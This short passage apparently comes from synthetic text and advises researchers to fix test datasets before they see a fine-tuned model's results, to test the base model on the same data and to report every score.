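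Researchers should choose the test datasets before they see the fine-tuned model's results on them, test the base model on the same datasets, and report every score.
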